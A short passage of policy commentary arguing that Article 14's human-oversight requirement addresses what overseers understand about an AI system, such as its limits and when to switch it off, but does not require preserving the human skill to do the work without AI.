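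Article 14 covers what overseers can understand about the system, but does not directly require anyone to preserve the skill of doing the work without AI. A provider could meet much of the requirement with clear displays, good instructions and a warning about automation bias. A regulator might argue that people who have lost their expertise can no longer detect anomalies, and this reading would protect skill indirectly. But an overseer could understand an agent's limits well, know when to switch it off, and still be unable to do its work afterwards.
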